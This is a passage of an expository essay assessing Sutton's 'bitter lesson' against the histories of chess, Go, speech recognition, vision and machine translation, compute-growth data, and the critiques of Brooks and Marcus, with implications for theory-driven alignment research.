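# The bitter lesson as evidence against elegant design in AI and alignment research

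## Sutton's argument and two meanings of elegance

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit computation have in the long run beaten methods built on human knowledge. The computer scientist Rich Sutton presented it in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), as the biggest lesson of 70 years of AI research. He called it bitter because researchers had favoured the methods built on human knowledge.

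The claim has since entered debates about AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Theory-driven alignment research seeks a general theory of agents first, then uses it to develop methods for making AI safe. If careful theories of chess lost to raw computation, a careful theory of agents might lose in the same way. Whether that follows depends on what Sutton claimed and which kind of elegance he opposed.

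### Compute, search, learning and built-in structure

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, and that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took 3.1 × 10²³, about 660,000 times as many.

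Search means finding a good action or answer by examining many possibilities. A chess program tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to the reply. With thirty moves available at every turn and no shortcuts, looking four moves ahead (counting both sides) leads to 810,000 positions. A machine thirty times as fast can look one move further without any added chess knowledge.

Learning means using data or experience to adjust a system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, instead of writing that behaviour by hand. The experience does not have to come from people. In self-play, for example, a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results which positions tend to lead to wins.

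Built-in structure, also called an inductive bias, is an assumption about the problem that designers fix before learning starts. The textbook example is convolution, in which an image network applies the same small pattern detector at every place in the picture, so it does not have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each place.

Every learner relies on some such assumptions. According to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in physics, researchers can choose only which bias to include and how explicitly to encode it. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, looks like a universal learner because it works on text, images and audio. The paper attributes this range to the transformer's soft preference for low-complexity solutions, which matches properties that natural datasets share. A general method therefore differs from a structured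 one in degree, in that its assumptions are weaker and suit more problems.

### The argument step by step

Sutton starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Most researchers have nevertheless worked as if the compute available to them were constant. If it were, he grants, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, massively more compute becomes available to researchers whose methods can use it.

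The premise needs some correction, because cheaper computation accounts for the smaller part of the recent growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI calculates that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It grew almost not at all until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Spending on training runs has meanwhile grown 3.5-fold a year, and 3.5 times 1.49 gives roughly the fivefold total. Epoch AI also splits the growth since 2018 by physical source: each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long.

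Sutton's argument still holds, because a general method benefits from more compute whether the compute got cheaper or people spent more on it. But the argument becomes more conditional. Spending cannot grow by 3.5 times a year indefinitely, and once that growth stops, compute will grow only through falling prices, which is slower.

Sutton says that relying on human knowledge and relying on computation need not conflict, but he thinks they do in practice, for three reasons. Time spent on one is not spent on the other. Researchers become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. And human knowledge tends to complicate a method in ways that make it less able to take advantage of computation. A field with enough people to pursue both approaches could avoid the first two problems, but more people would do little about the third.

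He then rests the lesson on four observations, which he draws from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision:

1. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their systems.
2. This always helps in the short term, and it satisfies the researcher personally.
3. In the long run it levels off, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales computation by search and learning.

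Search and learning are, in his view, the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

The word "eventually" makes the lesson hard to refute. Where a knowledge-based method still leads, a defender can always reply that there is not yet enough compute. The claim becomes testable only when someone specifies an amount of compute or a length of time.

The cost premise also does not account for the third observation. Cheap compute explains why a general method keeps improving, but the structured method runs on the same chips, so if it levels off, something must be wrong with the structure itself.

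Sutton's second general point is that the contents of minds are "irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His examples are space, objects, multiple agents and symmetries. He argues that these belong to an endlessly complex outside world, so designers should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. If he is right, any short account of objects or space is an approximation whose errors stay in the system however much compute it uses, which would produce the levelling-off he describes.

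*Understanding the World Through Action* (2021), a paper on learning without human labels, similarly describes expert performance as involving "a mess of special cases, exceptions, and patterns" that people use with ease but struggle to put into words. An expert who dictates rules to a programmer can pass on only the part she can state.

Respected researchers have held the opposite view. Yann LeCun, best known for his work on convolution, wrote in 1989 that "generalization goes up ... as the amount of built-in knowledge goes up". *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a critique of claims that game-playing systems learn from nothing, quotes this with approval but notes that LeCun has since argued strenuously against innate structure.

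Convolution is also awkward for Sutton. He lists symmetries among the things designers should not build in, yet he writes that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariances. Convolution builds in a symmetry, since shifting the picture shifts the detector's response with it. The "only" suggests he regards this as a small concession, but he gives no rule for how much structure is too much.

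### Elegance of the theory, simplicity of the method

People who cite the bitter lesson against elegant design can mean either of two things by "elegant".

Elegance of the built-in theory means the appeal of a neat account of a domain or a mind that designers put into a system, such as a compact grammar for a language or a scheme that describes every object as a combination of a few solid shapes. Simplicity of the method means that the method needs few ideas, however complex the things it learns. A system can have either without the other. Nobody would call the billions of parameters in a large language model a neat theory of language, but the core of the procedure that sets them is simply to predict the next piece of text, compare the prediction with the real text, and adjust the parameters to reduce the error.

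Sutton criticizes building elegant theories into AI systems, but he favors simple methods. He describes the approach that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as "simpler" than the one specialists in chess knowledge had been pursuing. His technical objection to building in human knowledge is that it complicates methods. He never uses the word "elegant", so his essay is not evidence against elegance as such, and it supports a preference for methods with few parts.

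An earlier attack did use the word. Pereira (2009), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, announced an article he had written with Alon Halevy and Peter Norvig when all three were at Google. They wanted researchers to stop acting as if their goal were to write "extremely elegant theories", and instead to embrace complexity and rely on data. Here too the target is a theory of the domain. The abstract, reprinted in the data-mining newsletter KDnuggets (2009), limits the claim to problems that involve interacting with humans, such as understanding language, which have not yielded to "concise, neat formulas like F = ma". The comparison implies that some domains do have a short and correct theory, an exception Sutton does not make.

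*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a paper on the preference for simplicity in machine learning, describes Sutton's essay in passing as a well-known criticism of anthropomorphism. That fits his warning against building in "how we think we think". Introspection is a poor guide to how minds work, so on this reading an assumption drawn from physics is less suspect than one drawn from a researcher's impression of how she plays chess, though Sutton's inclusion of symmetries suggests he would distrust both.

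The lesson is also not evidence against specialised systems. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson in full but distinguishes domain knowledge from domain specialisation. As computation grows, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but the system will still do better if it works only on proteins.

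### An invented example

The arithmetic of the argument is easier to see with numbers. The ones below are invented and describe no real system.

Suppose two methods work on the same problem, each using compute C. The structured method has an error of 0.10 + 0.40/√C, and the general method has an error of 1/√C. The structured method has 0.40 in place of 1 because its designers' assumptions reduce how much the system has to learn. But those assumptions are slightly false, which adds an error of 0.10 that no amount of compute removes. The last column of the table shows the error the structured method would have if its assumptions were exactly true and the 0.10 vanished.

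| Compute C | General method | Structured, slightly false | Structured, exactly true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 36 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.104 | 0.004 |

The general method and the slightly false one meet where 1/√C = 0.10 + 0.40/√C. Subtracting 0.40/√C from both sides gives 0.60/√C = 0.10, so √C = 6 and C = 36, which is about 5.2 doublings of compute from C = 1. The columns show the last three of Sutton's four observations: the built-in knowledge helps at first, its benefit levels off, and the general method overtakes the slightly false one.

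The time needed for 5.2 doublings depends on the laboratory's budget. At the pace of frontier language models, one doubling every 5.2 months, they take about 27 months, which is close to Sutton's "slightly longer time than a typical research project". A laboratory with a constant budget gains only from better chips, at one doubling every 1.7 years, so it would wait about nine years, long enough for a researcher to reasonably build a career on the structured method.

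The crossing point is also very sensitive to how false the assumptions are. It lies at C = (0.60/f)², where f is the floor, the error that more compute can't remove. Halving the floor quadruples the compute needed to reach it. With a floor of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the curves meet only at C = 3,600, after 11.8 doublings, or about five years at the frontier pace and twenty on a constant budget. Anyone who compared the two methods before then would see the structured one ahead and would struggle to tell a nearly true assumption from an exactly true one.

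If the assumptions are exactly true, the two methods' error curves never cross. At every scale, the general method's error is 2.5 times as large for equal compute, and it needs 2.5² = 6.25 times the compute to match a given error. That is 2.6 doublings, or about 14 months of growth at the frontier pace, so a laboratory might well decide that building in the true structure is not worth the engineering effort.

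The constant factor comes from the example's assumption that both errors shrink with the square root of compute. Real methods may improve at different rates. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of the debate over scale and structure, cites Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's work on networks that predict the forces between atoms. They found that the rate of improvement depends on the network's design, and that networks which respect the problem's symmetries keep their advantage as scale grows. When true structure gives a method faster improvement as well as a head start, the factor of extra compute that a general method needs grows with scale.

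### Is the built-in structure false, or only unnecessary?

The result in the example depends on the floor. If the structure that people build in is false, more compute exposes the error, and the designers would have done better to leave the structure out. If it is true, it keeps saving compute, and the strongest objection is that a rich enough laboratory can do without it. Sutton's second general point amounts to a bet that such structure is nearly always false. The history he tells shows which methods won, but they could have won whether the structure built into their rivals was true or false.

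Learning theory gives a reason why building in structure might be unnecessary even when the structure is true. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard result that the number of examples a learner needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules it must choose among. If an expert narrows the choice to a small class of rules and a general learner must consider a million times as many, the logarithm (to base 2) is only about 20 larger for the general learner. Roughly speaking, if each example eliminates half of the remaining wrong rules, twenty more examples make up for the expert's advice.

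The same holds when one counts the length of rules instead of their number. If a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its data, and the correct rule takes k bits to write down, the learner needs on the order of k/ε examples to reduce its error to ε. A general learner can express many more rules, but if it can still express the correct one almost as briefly, the guarantee changes by only a constant factor, much as the true structure in the invented example made a difference of a constant factor of 6.25. Yang and colleagues call this the "sweet lesson".

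The guarantee covers only new cases that come from the same source as the training data, and their paper is mainly about this limit. Two rules that agree on every training example can disagree everywhere else, and a preference for short rules may then select the wrong one.

They tested this on language models that solve nested problems, such as "double 2, square the result, add 1". In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes every step into one text and can look back at all of it. A recursive model starts a new text for each subproblem and returns only the answer. This isolation is built-in structure, based on the assumption that a subproblem's answer depends on nothing outside the subproblem.

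On new problems from the same source, the recursive model needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought model caught up with enough data. The chain-of-thought model's accuracy collapsed on problems with solutions only modestly longer than those in training, while the recursive model stayed accurate at much greater lengths. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to shortcuts. For example, an intermediate value that stays in the long text may happen to equal the final answer throughout training, so the chain-of-thought model learns to copy it, whereas the recursive model has no access to such values.

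The experiment assumes that problems split into self-contained parts, which is true here by design, so the result cannot show how often the assumption holds in real domains. It does show that "unnecessary" needs a qualification, because a structure can be unnecessary on familiar cases and still determine the outcome on unfamiliar ones. A defender of Sutton could answer that broader training data makes unfamiliar cases familiar, and that more compute makes broader training feasible. The strength of that answer depends on whether training can cover the cases that matter.

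The useful historical evidence is how each method's performance changed as compute grew. If a structured method leveled off while a general one kept improving, the structured method's assumptions were probably false. If it kept a steady lead at equal compute and lost only to rivals that used more, its assumptions were probably true, or close to it. Both cases are consistent with a general method holding the record in a given year.

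## The record in chess, Go, speech, vision and language

Sutton spends about a paragraph each on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and he treats the change in language processing as a consequence of the change in speech recognition. In all five fields, systems that search widely or learn from data have overtaken the hand-built systems of earlier decades. His summaries are less reliable on how much human knowledge the newer systems contained and on whether the hand-built ones had stopped improving.

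### Chess

A chess program can't search every line of play to the end of the game, so it has to estimate which side is better in the positions where it stops. Programmers call the rule that makes this estimate the evaluation function, and they have traditionally put most of their chess knowledge into it.

Sutton attributes Kasparov's defeat in 1997 to "massive, deep search". IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him, searched about 200 million positions a second using 30 general-purpose processors and 480 custom chess chips. But Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built it, also credit "a complex evaluation function" and a database of grandmaster games. The function had roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert analysis. Each feature pairs a pattern, such as a rook on a file with no pawns, with a number for its value. The designers wanted the chip to include every evaluation term in the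 chess books, plus terms to cover each known weakness of computer players.

Custom hardware made it practical to use all this knowledge. In an ordinary program, every extra feature takes time to compute, so the program examines fewer positions. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999) estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what one chess chip did for a single position. Sutton objects that built-in knowledge gets in the way of computation. IBM avoided this problem by designing the computer around the knowledge, but the solution was expensive and worked for only one game.

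Deep Blue is weak evidence for the bitter lesson. Sutton is right that programs built around search beat programs that used chess knowledge to search less, but his description of Deep Blue as "simpler" leaves out its 8,000 evaluation features. In *A Gamut of Games*, a survey of game-playing programs, Schaeffer (2001) gives a more balanced explanation, crediting their success to a better understanding of the problems, new algorithms and faster hardware together.

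A cleaner comparison came twenty years later with AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. It started with no chess knowledge beyond the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The program plays against itself, choosing moves with a search that uses these outputs to decide which lines to explore. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates move closer to the actual results and its move probabilities closer to the search's choices. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network can keep learning from it.

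*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) reported a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading conventional program. Stockfish scored a position by adding up hand-written features such as material, king safety and pawn structure. AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the other 72. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 points on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for chess.

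The conditions of AlphaZero's first match against Stockfish were not entirely fair. Stockfish had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed, and both programs had a fixed minute per move, which prevented Stockfish from saving time for difficult positions. In 2018, DeepMind published the results of a longer match under conditions closer to those of a tournament. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost 6, which corresponds to a lead of about 50 Elo points.

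AlphaZero beat Stockfish at chess while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, and it spent far more computation on judging each one. Sutton treats search and learning as complementary, as they were in AlphaZero, but in this match a program that relied more on learning beat one that relied more on search.

Silver and colleagues also varied the thinking time, and AlphaZero's strength rose faster than Stockfish's when both had more time. One would expect this if Stockfish's built-in assumptions were limiting its play. But the programs differed in how they searched and how they evaluated positions, so we can't tell from the match which difference mattered.

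In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network that scores positions from basic inputs such as where the pieces stand. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the network was trained on the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth. The developers kept the program's alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that provably can't change the choice of move. *SF wiki exploration NNUE training outer flow*, a copy of the program's documentation on the chess site Lichess, puts the hand-written evaluation about 250 Elo points below the network, a gap at which the weaker engine would score about 19% against the stronger. Since the search method was kept, most of Stockfish's weakness had been in its evaluation rather than its search.

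In 2023 Stockfish's developers deleted its hand-written evaluation. In the note accompanying the change, *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class" but said it had become unimportant to the program's strength. It still took up about a quarter of the code. By then the program used it only for positions that one side had nearly won, where its speed outweighed its inaccuracy. In three tests of 100,000 games each, removing it lowered Stockfish's rating by 2.35, 1.74 and 1.70 Elo points, with a margin of error of about one point each time. The search still contains rules written for chess.

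This strongly supports Sutton's claim that learned knowledge eventually beats hand-written knowledge. It gives less support to his claim that hand-written knowledge levels off first. Silver and colleagues describe conventional chess programs as having improved steadily for two decades after Deep Blue. Programmers continued to do useful work on hand-written evaluation functions for 23 years after 1997, and the functions were still improving when a learned method replaced them.

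### Go

Go offers far more choices than chess. After each player has moved once, 400 positions are possible in chess and nearly 130,000 in Go. Hand-written evaluation also worked badly in Go. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, says no scientist found successful heuristics for evaluating positions. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut guessed that a computer might need a hundred years or more to beat the best human players.

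Sutton's second observation, that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, fits Go poorly, because researchers put decades of work into programs that remained at a weak amateur level.

The first large advance in Go came in 2006 with a new algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search. It judges a position by playing many partly random games from it and counting the wins, then concentrates on the moves that have done well. It needs no theory of what a good position looks like, and it can use as much computation as is available. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* that it brought programs to the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. In 2008, the developers of MoGo, one such program, ran it on supercomputers.

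DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks that learned to predict the moves in human games and then improved through self-play. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, though they had to guess how many processing units each of AlphaGo's chips contained.

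AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. After three days of self-play, it beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. The two versions also had different networks, so the score does not isolate the effect of dropping human data. DeepMind isolated that effect better by training the same kind of network on human games. That network began stronger and remained better at predicting human experts' moves, but the self-taught network overtook it in strength within 24 hours. This single experiment showed the overtaking that Sutton describes, with human games in place of hand-written rules.

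AlphaGo Zero still relied on its designers' knowledge that rotating or reflecting a Go board changes nothing. Silver and colleagues trained it on all eight versions of each position and had it apply a random rotation or reflection before evaluating a position during search. AlphaZero dropped both techniques, because chess has no such symmetry and DeepMind wanted one algorithm for every game. It still beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero 60–40, so it did not need the symmetry assumption to win, even though the assumption was exactly true. AlphaZero did not play the strongest version of AlphaGo Zero, which had trained for about 100 times as long.

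MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, learned its own model of how moves change a game instead of using the rules to look ahead, as AlphaZero did. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It still relied on the environment for the legal moves in the current position and the result at the end of the game.

Sutton is right about the result in Go. He says that the efforts to avoid search proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale, and none of the later programs needed the hand-written Go knowledge of the 1980s and 1990s. However, he makes it sound as if Go took twenty years longer than chess because computers were too slow. Researchers also had to develop Monte Carlo tree search and, later, networks that could evaluate a Go position.

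### Speech recognition

In Sutton's account, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition in the 1970s. Some entrants used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical methods based on hidden Markov models, which did much more computation.

A hidden Markov model treats speech as produced by a sequence of states that are not directly observed, such as successive parts of a word. Each state has a probability of producing each kind of sound and of leading to each other state. The recogniser estimates these probabilities from earlier recordings and uses them to look for the sequence of states that best explains a new one.

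DARPA's programme ran from 1971 to 1976. It asked for systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Three of the systems came from Carnegie Mellon University:

- Hearsay-II had separate expert modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar, which posted their guesses in a shared memory and revised them in the light of one another's.
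- Dragon, James Baker's doctoral project, used a hidden Markov model. It followed every path through its network, which made it slow, and it did not compete in the final tests.
- Harpy, Bruce Lowerre's doctoral project, borrowed Dragon's idea of one large network but dropped its transition probabilities. Lowerre compiled a hand-written grammar and hand-written pronunciations into about 15,000 states. At each step the program kept only the most promising paths.

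Harpy won the competition in 1976. It understood about 95% of the test sentences, against about 90% for Hearsay-II on a smaller test, and it needed less computation. Harpy was a hybrid that applied one uniform search procedure to a great deal of human knowledge. The winner was therefore neither a hidden Markov model nor the system that used the most computation. Harpy's victory supports simple methods, as distinct from elegant theories, but it can't show that computation beats knowledge.

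Baker went to IBM, where a group under Frederick Jelinek estimated the probabilities in hidden Markov models from large amounts of speech and text, using very little linguistics. This became the standard approach during the 1980s. The DARPA tests had not measured how well systems adapted to new tasks. A statistical system could adapt by training on new recordings, whereas Harpy needed a new grammar because its existing one covered only the sentences its task required.

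Deep learning then displaced part of the statistical approach. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced the component that matched sounds to states with a deep neural network. Trained on 309 hours of telephone conversations, the new system got 18.5% of words wrong, compared with 27.4% for the older kind trained on the same recordings. The older kind also improved with more data, but it needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much, to reach 18.6%.

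Sutton is therefore right about the direction of the field over forty years and wrong about the contest he uses to illustrate it.

### Vision

For most of its history, computer vision relied on features that people designed. SIFT, one of the most successful, finds distinctive points in a picture and describes each by the directions in which brightness changes around it. The description stays nearly the same when the object is larger, smaller or rotated. HOG, another common design, summarises the directions of edges across a picture. These systems used learning only in the last step, to train a classifier that assigned a category to each set of features.

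In 2012, AlexNet replaced hand-designed features with learned ones. In that year's ImageNet competition, programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five of its guesses were wrong, was 15.3%. The runner-up, which used hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (2024), a study of computer-vision research, describes AlexNet's result as more than 10 percentage points better than those of earlier systems.

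The winning error rate came from averaging seven networks, two of which were also trained on a larger set of images. A single network without the extra images had an error rate of about 18%, so around a quarter of the winning lead came from the averaging and the additional data. The remaining 8 points were still a very large margin for a competition of this kind.

Sutton writes that vision researchers once searched for edges, generalised cylinders or SIFT features, and that "today all this is discarded". He is right that designers no longer build these features into their systems, but the first layer of AlexNet learned to detect patches of colour and edges at various angles. Earlier researchers were right that edges matter, but they mistakenly thought somebody had to write the edge detectors by hand. Generalised cylinders, which describe objects as solid shapes swept along an axis, have no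 obvious counterpart in what the network learned.

AlexNet also kept convolution, though later networks have managed without even that.

The pattern may be weaker for three-dimensional scenes. A vision laboratory at Brown University (2026) agrees that the bitter lesson has held in computer vision for some time, but points out that some 3D systems need little data. TRELLIS, which generates 3D objects, was trained on fewer than a million examples, and two leading systems for reconstructing scenes from photographs were trained on 8 to 20 million. The laboratory says this observation still needs proper measurement. If it holds up, the kind of data a system receives, which Sutton hardly discusses, may matter as much as the amount of computation.

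### Language

Machine translation followed the same sequence more slowly. Linguists built the first systems from dictionaries and grammatical rules. Around 1990, members of IBM's speech group tried a statistical method on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. To translate a French sentence, their system looked for an English sentence with a high product of two probabilities, how likely it was as English and how likely it was to correspond to the French. The system estimated both by counting patterns in the text.

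In DARPA's evaluations in the early 1990s, judges found that IBM's statistical system produced more fluent translations than Systran, a long-established rule-based system, but that Systran conveyed more of the original meaning. Statistical translation took over during the 2000s, when far more translated text was available.

Neural networks later replaced statistical methods in machine translation. Researchers compare translation systems by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the output matches human translations. On a standard English-to-French test, an early neural system scored 34.8 in 2014, against 33.3 for a statistical one. Three years later, the transformer scored 41.8. On English to German it scored 28.4, more than two points above the previous best. These transformer results come from the abstract of *Attention Is All You Need*, which *Learning the Bitter Lesson* reprints.

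According to the same abstract, the transformer trained in 3.5 days on eight graphics processors, using a small fraction of the computation that earlier leading systems needed. Its victory over them in 2017 therefore came from better design. The design dropped recurrence, in which a network reads a sentence one word at a time and each step has to wait for the one before. A transformer can process all the words of a training sentence at once, so it makes good use of chips that perform many calculations in parallel. This fits Sutton's preference for methods that can use more computation, but people had to invent the method first.

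Sutton's remark that statistics and computation came to dominate language processing "gradually over decades" is accurate for translation. Each new method removed hand-written structure, first the grammatical rules and then the separate tables of words and phrases. Each also depended on large amounts of human-translated text. Researchers disagree about whether large language models, which learn from human writing, fit the lesson.

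### Measuring the pattern

Five histories that one person selected make a small sample, and two groups have tried to measure the pattern more systematically.

*Learning the Bitter Lesson* examined papers from CVPR, the main conference on computer vision, taking a random sample of about 200 for each year from 2005 to 2024. Three language models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, scored each paper from its title and abstract. They gave scores from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether the paper favoured learning over hand engineering and whether its method would improve with more computation. The study then compared the scores with each paper's citation count.

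Scores for learning and scalability rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020, but the score for search did not rise in the same way. Papers with higher total scores tended to receive more citations. In 2017, each additional point out of a possible 50 was associated with about 20% more citations. The total score explained at most 17% of the variation in citations, in 2015, but less than 10% in most years and almost none in 2021.

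The scoring has a serious flaw. The instructions to the models listed deep learning as an example of learning and of generality, and hand-crafted features as an example of the opposite. Vision researchers adopted deep learning in those years, so the scores would have risen even if the field had learned nothing more general from Sutton. The instructions for the search question even counted gradient descent, which trains nearly every neural network, as a form of search. If the models had applied that definition consistently, the search score should have risen as deep learning spread.

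No human experts checked the ratings, so the study relies on agreement among the three models. Agreement was moderate on four questions and close to zero on the fifth, about whether a paper favoured fundamental principles over imitating human cognition. Models trained on similar text can agree because they share a bias. They may also have given famous papers high scores because they recognised them, which would link scores to citation counts regardless of the papers' content. Even a perfect version of the study would show only what vision researchers came to value, because citations measure influence rather than how well a method worked.

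Thompson and colleagues collected data on computing power and performance in five areas. They estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power, and how much of the variation in performance computing power could explain. Because two quantities that both rise over time will correlate even if neither affects the other, they repeated the analysis on changes from one observation to the next. The last column of the table gives the result of this stricter test.

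| Area | Improvement per tenfold increase in computing power | Observations in main analysis | Variation explained | Variation explained, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 31 | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 104 | 49% | 24% |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.33 °F less error | 22 | 94% | 37% |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 33 | 85% | 18% |
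| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 5 | 87% | 95% |

Under the stricter test, computing power's estimated share of progress in chess falls from 88% to 3%. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is in one way too strict, because it counts only immediate effects and programmers need time to take advantage of new hardware. Still, an estimate that depends so heavily on the method can't support a precise claim about computing power's share of progress. The protein result holds under the stricter test, but it rests on five systems, because almost none of the roughly 200 papers the researchers reviewed reported how much computation was used.

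Thompson and colleagues rely on engineering tests instead of statistics to argue that computing power causes the improvement. A weather service, for example, can run the same model for longer and see whether the forecast gets better. They add that organisations have paid hundreds of millions of dollars for larger machines, which would make little sense if the machines did not help. Both arguments are convincing evidence that computing power matters, but weaker evidence of how much of the improvement it caused, because software improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates implicitly include the changes in algorithms needed to exploit new hardware. They also cite a test which found that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue reached that level several years later with vastly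 more computing power.

Measuring computing power in chess by positions examined per second mixes the effects of hardware and software. If a programmer makes the search more efficient, measured computing power rises even though the computer is no faster. By the same measure, AlphaZero had about a thousandth of Stockfish's computing power when it beat Stockfish.

Stockfish gained about 250 points when its developers replaced the hand-written evaluation with a network. By the 242-point estimate, a tenfold increase in computing power would have added roughly as much. At the 38% annual growth that Thompson and colleagues found for chess, a tenfold increase takes about seven years.

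The study has a more basic limit as evidence for the bitter lesson. It tests whether more computing power improves results, whereas Sutton claims that general methods make better use of computing power than methods built on human knowledge. Most of the chess programs in the data had hand-written evaluation functions, and they improved with computing power too.

Weather forecasting, a clear case of built-in theory, has among the strongest relationships between computing power and performance. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into blocks and use physics equations to calculate how each block affects its neighbours. More computing power allows smaller blocks. The European forecasting centre went from blocks 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, and the average error of American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. More computation improved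 this theory-based method for 45 years, probably because the theory was very nearly true. Since 2023, learned models have outperformed the physical ones on many medium-range forecasts, using far less computation per forecast. They learned from decades of weather records that the physical models had helped to reconstruct.

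## The objection that human design was moved, not removed

The learned weather models were trained partly on data produced using the physical models they now outperform. Several of Sutton's critics think relying on earlier work in this way is normal. They think the people who build successful AI systems put in as much thought as their predecessors did, and that Sutton overlooks it because it no longer takes the form of rules about chess or grammar.

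### Brooks: count the total cost

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson* (2019), which lists the places where he thinks the human work went. People designed the convolution in image networks and labelled the training images. For most problems they also had to choose a network architecture and a training procedure. As ordinary processors stopped improving quickly, engineers began designing chips around particular networks.

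Brooks's best example is an image network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake, he says, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red under different kinds of light. An engineer could build that ability, called colour constancy, into the network. If she instead collects labelled pictures until the network learns it, Brooks argues, she is building in the same knowledge through the labels. He calls it "sleight of hand" to say that such a system succeeded without human knowledge, and he proposes comparing methods by the total ingenuity, money and energy they require.

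Some of Brooks's argument has held up poorly. Brooks wrote that most problems needed their own architecture, but the transformer now handles text, images and audio. People had to invent it, but they could then use it in many fields, so each problem took less design work. By Brooks's own standard of total cost, that favours Sutton. Language models also need few labels because they learn mostly by predicting text. Brooks expected each new problem to need new hardware, but laboratories train very different systems on the same families of chips.

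He was right to warn that the cost of learning everything from data would exclude individuals and even large university departments. Spending on frontier training runs has since risen steeply.

Brooks's argument also works better against the claim that AI needs no human ingenuity than against Sutton's weaker claim. Sutton wants researchers to spend their ingenuity on methods that can discover things, so inventing the transformer is the kind of work he recommends. Labels are a harder case for him because they carry knowledge of the domain. But an annotator only has to recognise a stop sign, while a programmer who writes a rule has to explain how she recognises it. The human contribution did move, as Brooks says, but moving it from rules to labelled examples also let systems use knowledge that rules can't transfer.

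### Marcus: AlphaZero was not a blank slate

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He treats cognition as a function of built-in algorithms, built-in ways of representing the world, built-in knowledge, and experience. A blank slate would have no built-in representations or knowledge and almost no built-in algorithms. AlphaGo Zero had the rules of Go, a representation of the board, convolution, and Monte Carlo tree search, none of which it learned. When DeepMind moved on to chess, people decided to drop the tricks that relied on the symmetry of the Go board.

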